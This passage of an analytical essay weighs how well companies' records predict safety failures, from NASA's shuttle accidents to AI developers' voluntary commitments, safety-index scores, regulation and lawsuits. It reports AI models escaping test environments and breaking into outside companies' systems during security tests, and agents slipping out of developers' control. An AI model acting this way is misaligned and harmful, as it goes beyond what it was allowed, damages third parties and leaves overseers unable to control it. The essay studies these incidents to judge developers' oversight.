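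The second accident is weaker evidence than the documents are, because NASA could have become much safer and still lost another shuttle. In 1989 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, calculated that a shuttle with 98% reliability would have an even chance of another loss within 34 flights. If NASA had halved the risk from 2% to 1% per flight, the chance of at least one loss over the 87 missions between the return to flight and the Columbia accident would still have been about 58%.

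Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the Board's report that compares the two accidents, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, so the report doesn't independently confirm her theory. But she had published the theory seven years before Columbia, so she didn't invent it to fit the second accident.

### Naming a culture only after the accident

Morrow and colleagues list five disasters between 2005 and 2011 that investigators blamed on safety culture, including Texas City, Deepwater Horizon and the Fukushima nuclear accident. Critics can reasonably object that safety culture explains nothing if it can be blamed for every disaster. Accident investigators rarely visit similar organisations that haven't had accidents, where the same problems may be just as common. For example, if investigators found schedule pressure behind nine in ten accidents, but nine in ten similar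 organisations without accidents were under the same pressure, the finding would be useless for prediction.

The Columbia board tried to avoid hindsight by reconstructing each decision as it looked to the engineers at the time. But it also predicted that NASA's renewed vigilance would "inevitably dissipate over time", without saying when this would happen or how anyone could detect it.

In February 2026, NASA classified the troubled 2024 test flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule as its most serious type of mishap, the same classification as the Challenger and Columbia disasters, although both Starliner astronauts survived. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, considered decision-making and leadership more troubling than the hardware (Scientific American). He also said that pressure to keep Boeing involved had delayed the classification (ClickOrlando, *NASA boss blasts Boeing, agency managers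 for Starliner's botched astronaut flight*, 2026).

This fits the Board's prediction, but so would almost any serious problem at NASA after 2003. The shared classification is weak evidence of similarity, because damage of more than $2 million is enough to qualify, according to KQ2. A better parallel is that NASA at first let the programme responsible for Starliner investigate itself, which resembles the weak independent checking before both shuttle accidents.

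Surveys partly answer the objection, because researchers can score every site before they know which ones will have trouble. The nuclear study did this for 2011 and found a modest link between the scores and later trouble. But an older review published by the NRC concluded that researchers still had to find reliable indicators of safety culture, and Morrow and colleagues noted in 2014 that there was no established threshold for a healthy culture.

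A fair test of whether culture surveys predict safety problems would need a fixed questionnaire, a date, and an outcome common enough to count. Researchers could survey refineries in January, publish the scores, and predict which would have the most leaks over the next three years. They would have to include refineries that had never had a serious accident, and report wrong predictions as well as correct ones. They would also need a second forecast based only on each refinery's size, equipment and past leaks. The culture scores would be useful if they improved on that forecast.

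Such a test would need about 130 sites to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.24, roughly twice the number of nuclear sites in the United States. To learn whether culture persists, researchers would also have to repeat the survey for years and check whether scores changed when a site's managers, owner or budget did.

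## What the evidence supports when judging AI developers

The companies that build advanced AI have made many promises about safety but have almost no record of established violations. Anyone trying to predict their conduct has to rely mostly on scorecards of voluntary commitments, a few unresolved legal cases, former employees' accounts and the companies' own reports of what went wrong.

### Promises to the White House and at Seoul

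In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. Eight more signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company let outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. A company scored a point only if its own published documents showed that it had taken the relevant action by the end of 2024.

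The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon made up the rest of the top six, and each scored at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16, including Meta, scored zero. Weights are the numbers that store what a model has learned, and a thief could use them to run a copy of it.

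The scores measure openness at least as much as compliance, because a zero may only mean that a company published nothing on the subject. The companies had promised to publish information for only one of the eight commitments, and a firm has good reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights. The commitment to protect weights covered only unreleased ones, and Meta was publicly releasing the weights of its main models at the time. Apple had had five months to act, while the first signatories had had 17.

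At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies also agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks and, in extreme cases, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Publishing a framework is easy to check, and eight of the twenty hadn't done it by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). One of the eight, the Chinese developer Zhipu (now called Z.ai), still had none in mid-2026. This is one of the clearest broken promises in the field, though a company without a published framework may still test its models carefully.

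Most of the promises in the frameworks are harder to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 frameworks against 65 criteria. The scores were low, which may be natural in a young field. The commitments were also often too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them.

A company can also rewrite a voluntary promise before it has to keep it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approach dangerous limits, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The usual defence is that a company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival.

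A company doesn't commit a breach by changing its own policy, so the change would never appear on an enforcement record. But it shows how long the company keeps a promise once doing so hurts its business. All four companies changed their policies in the same direction, which suggests that competition explains the changes better than any one company's character does.

### What a safety index measures

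The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from advanced AI. Its index scores nine developers on 37 indicators, using grades from seven outside experts who reviewed evidence collected up to June 2026. The table shows the index's results beside the White House scores.

| Developer | Index score (maximum 4.3) | Published safety framework | Answered the index's survey | White House score |
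|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Yes | Yes | At least 60% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Yes | Yes | 83% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Yes | Yes | At least 60% (Google) |
| Meta | 1.32 | Yes | Yes | At least 60% |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | No | Yes | Didn't sign |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | No | No | Didn't sign |
| xAI | 0.65 | Yes | No | Didn't sign |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No | No | Didn't sign |
| Mistral | 0.33 | No | No | Didn't sign |

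The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives the experts more to credit, and taking part is itself one of the 37 indicators. Another is whether a company endorsed a statement the Institute organised in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, though a very careful company could disagree with that statement.

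The Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It also has trouble distinguishing a company with poor practices from one that doesn't describe its practices.

Rankings can also change within half a year. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI had stopped answering the survey, so part of its fall may reflect missing information. Still, a grade from two years ago is probably a poor guide to a company's present conduct.

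### Duties that regulators can enforce

Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that build the most powerful models must assess and limit the dangers those models create. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce this requirement only since August 2, 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

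In October 2026, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after models from both companies broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

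A request for information is weak evidence of wrongdoing. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world, so receiving one may partly reflect a company's size. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, dates the requests to August 24 and describes them as testing whether providers had prepared for the new rules. Lawyers dispute whether the EU AI Act covers testing, because it exempts research.

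California passed its own law on advanced AI, SB 53, in 2025. The law relies on companies to design and disclose their own safety practices, while government bodies check the claims. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) call it a critical first step in *Trust but Verify*, but think the state needs better ways to evaluate models and more information about serious incidents.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. SB 53 didn't cover this incident, the best-known so far (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the hack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request may be sincere, but asking for a stricter law commits a company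 to little until the law passes.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 under older laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of AI agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

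Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted one violation per incident, 80 incidents would cost $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, but the penalties probably matter less than the orders Bonta wants, which would force OpenAI to change its practices.

No leading developer seems to have an established breach of either law on its record yet. If OpenAI settles with California, it will have an entry on its record that Anthropic, Google and Meta lack, even though models from all four companies have entered outsiders' systems. That difference could be fair, since the complaint also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public, but it could reflect which incident got the most attention. Bonta's investigation began with the Hugging Face breach, although *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves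 Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) mentions wider monitoring of the industry.

### Incidents that companies disclose

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September 2026 in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company judged that the models had behaved recklessly but found no attempt at concealment. Meta confirmed a similar incident, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google also confirmed a similar incident, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

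The four developers with these incidents are also the top four in the safety index. This is probably because they have some of the most capable models, run more tests on them, and are more likely to notice and report what goes wrong. The overlap doesn't show that the index ranks developers in the wrong order or that good safety practices cause break-ins.

Suppose a careful developer has 20 incidents a year and its monitoring catches 90% of them, while a careless one has 60 and catches 10%. If both publish everything they find, the careful developer will report 18 incidents and the careless one six, so the careful developer will look more dangerous even though it had a third as many incidents.

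Disclosure can hurt a company in other ways. OpenAI was the only developer in the index to explain how its outside testing related to its internal use of new models. It said that outsiders finished testing only after a period of broad internal use, and the index then recommended that it assess the risks of such use earlier. Other developers may do the same or worse, but they had disclosed nothing on this point for the experts to criticise. Bonta's complaint against OpenAI likewise cites the company's own reports about how hard its models are to supervise.

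But not every disclosure deserves a reward. Hugging Face detected and stopped the July intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco. OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet about an attack that the victim had already found. A report of an incident that no outsider knew about is better evidence of openness. And if the figures in Bonta's complaint are right, OpenAI had published only about a third of the incidents it knew of.

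Regulators could make incident counts more comparable by requiring every developer to report the same kinds of events and how much testing it did. Until then, the number of disclosed incidents is a poor way to rank companies. A company's response to an incident is more informative, because outsiders can check whether the same failure happens again.

### What departing employees say

The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that AI labs were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on making AI systems behave as intended, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Hubinger was giving a personal view and that he also judged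 current models to be low-risk.

A month later David Robinson, who had led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left and called the company's culture "broken". In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he wrote that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices (The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026)). Robinson also objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing products and fixing problems as they appear, which he said "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as the systems become more capable (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026)).

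Employees can see things that outsiders can't. A former Boeing manager warned about problems at the 737 factory before the crashes, and employees' ratings of their companies predicted fraud cases. But those ratings were averages of many people's views, whereas a resignation reflects the view of one person, who is usually unhappy with the company. To measure how well resignations predict trouble, a researcher would also have to count the safety staff who quit companies where nothing went wrong afterwards.

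Hubinger's reply is unusually strong evidence, because people rarely concede such a criticism of their current employer. Robinson's account is useful because it describes a specific process that an auditor could check, for example by comparing the dates of safety tests with launch dates.

Neither departure helps much in ranking developers, since Coxon and Robinson both criticised the industry as well as their own employers. A lack of public criticism from a company's staff isn't reassuring either. The index's experts thought Meta had a reasonable whistleblowing policy on paper but undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. If they are right, Meta's employees may have concerns that nobody outside the company hears.

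### The argument over Meta

Meta is the hardest developer to judge because its long record comes from a different business. The argument against trusting it on AI is that Facebook allegedly broke its promises about users' data for years under its 2012 order, because its managers put growth and advertising first. Mark Zuckerberg ran the company then and still does, so, on this view, the same priorities will decide how carefully Meta tests its AI models and whether it keeps its promises about them.

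The argument needs each of these steps, and the evidence for them gets weaker as it goes on.

| Step | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Meta broke earlier promises | The $5 billion settlement with the FTC and the 2026 privacy ruling in New Mexico | Strong, though Meta disputes the FTC's newer allegations |
| The cause lies in Meta and its leaders | Antitrust offending fell after a change of chief executive in one small study, but Twitter misused phone numbers just as Facebook did | Mixed |
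| The same cause affects other areas of law | Companies with worse safety, labour, antitrust and environmental records were somewhat more likely to misreport their accounts | Real but small |
| It affects how Meta handles advanced AI | Middling scores on public commitments and indexes | Weak |

The third step matters most because it would make a privacy record evidence about AI safety. In the research on false accounts, a record one standard deviation worse raised the chance of an SEC case by 20% to 25%. If one AI developer in ten broke a serious safety commitment each year, a 25% increase would raise Meta's chance of doing so from 10% to 12.5%. Even if the chance doubled to 20%, there would still be an 80% chance that Meta kept its commitments that year. The SEC estimates come from accounting, so nobody knows whether the effect on AI safety would be larger or smaller.

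Meta's record on AI doesn't stand out. It scored above average on the White House commitments and ranked fourth of nine on the index, well behind the three leaders but ahead of several companies with no comparable history. The index criticised Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, but not Meta, for reassuring public messages that didn't match their conduct. The non-disparagement agreement is probably the best evidence that a problem in Meta's older business extends to AI, because a company that discourages criticism is likely to do so in all its divisions.

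Meta's record should count for more when the company makes promises about privacy or children than when it makes promises about catastrophic risks. Meta's defenders can argue that social media and advanced AI involve different products, people, laws and risks, and they are at least partly right about the products. Facebook made money by using people's data, and the company has no similar way to profit from a model that could help someone build a weapon. But a chatbot that keeps teenagers talking is a lot like a social network.

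There is less evidence for the point about people. AI researchers didn't run Facebook's data-sharing programme, and studies of factories suggest that local staff and equipment can matter more than the owner. But the researchers don't make the final decision on when to launch a model. At BP, Boeing and NASA, engineers and auditors often knew about a danger that executives failed to fix.

New laws could also change Meta's behaviour, but it is too early to tell, because the AI Office has had its enforcement powers for four months. The FTC had an order against Facebook for seven years before it fined the company over breaches of it, so regulators may not enforce a new law soon, even if it carries penalties.

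A company can neglect a rare danger even when the resulting disaster would cost it billions. BP had every reason to avoid another explosion at Texas City, but it left hazards uncorrected there after the first one. This weakens the argument that Meta should be more careful with AI than it was with privacy because an AI disaster would hurt Meta itself, whereas its privacy violations mostly harmed users.

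Meta's history is a good reason for regulators to check its claims about AI, starting with those about privacy and children. But it doesn't justify assuming that Meta is more likely to cause a catastrophe than xAI or Mistral, which have shorter records and lower scores.

### Why findings from older industries transfer poorly

The Dutch study of chemical companies used nearly 6,000 inspections of 567 firms. The AI industry has about a dozen leading developers, and their oldest joint commitments date from 2023. With so little data, even a correct regression model could produce a misleading result, as probably happened in the study of 55 American companies' safety violations.

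Regulators have also done few inspections. The EU's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). With so few inspectors, a clean record is weak evidence that a developer follows the rules.

No company could violate the AI Act's duties before they existed, so every developer starts with a clean record under the Act. As cases accumulate, a growing share will involve companies with an earlier case, just as repeat offenders became more common in the federal prosecution data. People will probably take this as a sign that AI companies are behaving worse, even if their conduct hasn't changed.

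AI companies also change unusually fast. Robinson had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company". OpenAI has since restructured as a for-profit company. The Justice Department generally gives less weight to civil settlements after five years, but most of OpenAI's staff may have joined more recently than that. However, the founders and chief executives of several AI developers have stayed, so a company's record may still be useful evidence about the people in charge even if it is out of date for the staff.

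The worst harms happen too rarely for a count of past cases to measure the risk. Suppose each of nine developers had a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe every year. There would be a 44% chance that none of them caused one in three years. If each developer's yearly risk were 10%, that chance would fall to about 6%. Three years without a catastrophe would therefore rule out only a very high risk.

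Smaller failures are easier to count, so the oil industry now tracks leaks. A model that gets out of its test environment may be the AI equivalent of a leak. Refinery engineers understand how a leak becomes an explosion, but nobody has shown that developers with more escapes are more likely to cause a catastrophe. Escapes are still worth counting because they show whether a company can control its own experiments.

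### Facts that deserve weight

A repeated breach of the same kind of promise deserves the most weight, especially if the company knew about the problem and had said it would fix it. Studies of follow-up inspections give this some support, and the records of companies under legal orders, such as BP at Texas City, give it stronger support. OpenAI says it has built more isolated test environments since July 2026. If its models escape again because of the same weakness, that would be much stronger evidence against the company than the incidents before the fix. The same standard applies to Anthropic, Google and Meta.

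A company's past misconduct is a better guide to its future compliance if neither its leaders nor its incentives have changed. The evidence on leaders comes from a regression study that followed manufacturers through changes of chief executive, and the evidence on incentives mainly from accident investigations. At NASA, schedule pressure returned under new leaders. An AI developer that appoints a new head of safety but keeps the same launch schedule has probably changed less than it appears.

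A company's behavior after outside supervision ends is better evidence of future compliance than its behavior during supervision, since violations in the difference-in-differences study seem to have risen again after monitors left. No AI developer has yet been through a long period of outside supervision that then ended. If a court puts OpenAI under an order, its conduct in the first years after the order expires will be more informative than its conduct under the order.

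Several years of incidents are better evidence than one bad year, provided that the counts are adjusted for how much testing the company did. The evidence comes from OSHA's inspection lottery, where a four-year injury record would have guided inspectors much better than a single year's rate. For AI developers, a useful measure might be escapes per thousand security tests, with every company using the same definition of an escape.

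The record of the whole industry deserves weight too. In the regression study of false accounts, an industry's record predicted trouble better than a company's own record. This may also be true of AI, since the leading developers have weakened the same pledges and had similar incidents within months of each other. The EU has only 36 people to evaluate models, so it would probably learn more by checking one important promise at every leading developer than by concentrating on the company with the worst publicity.
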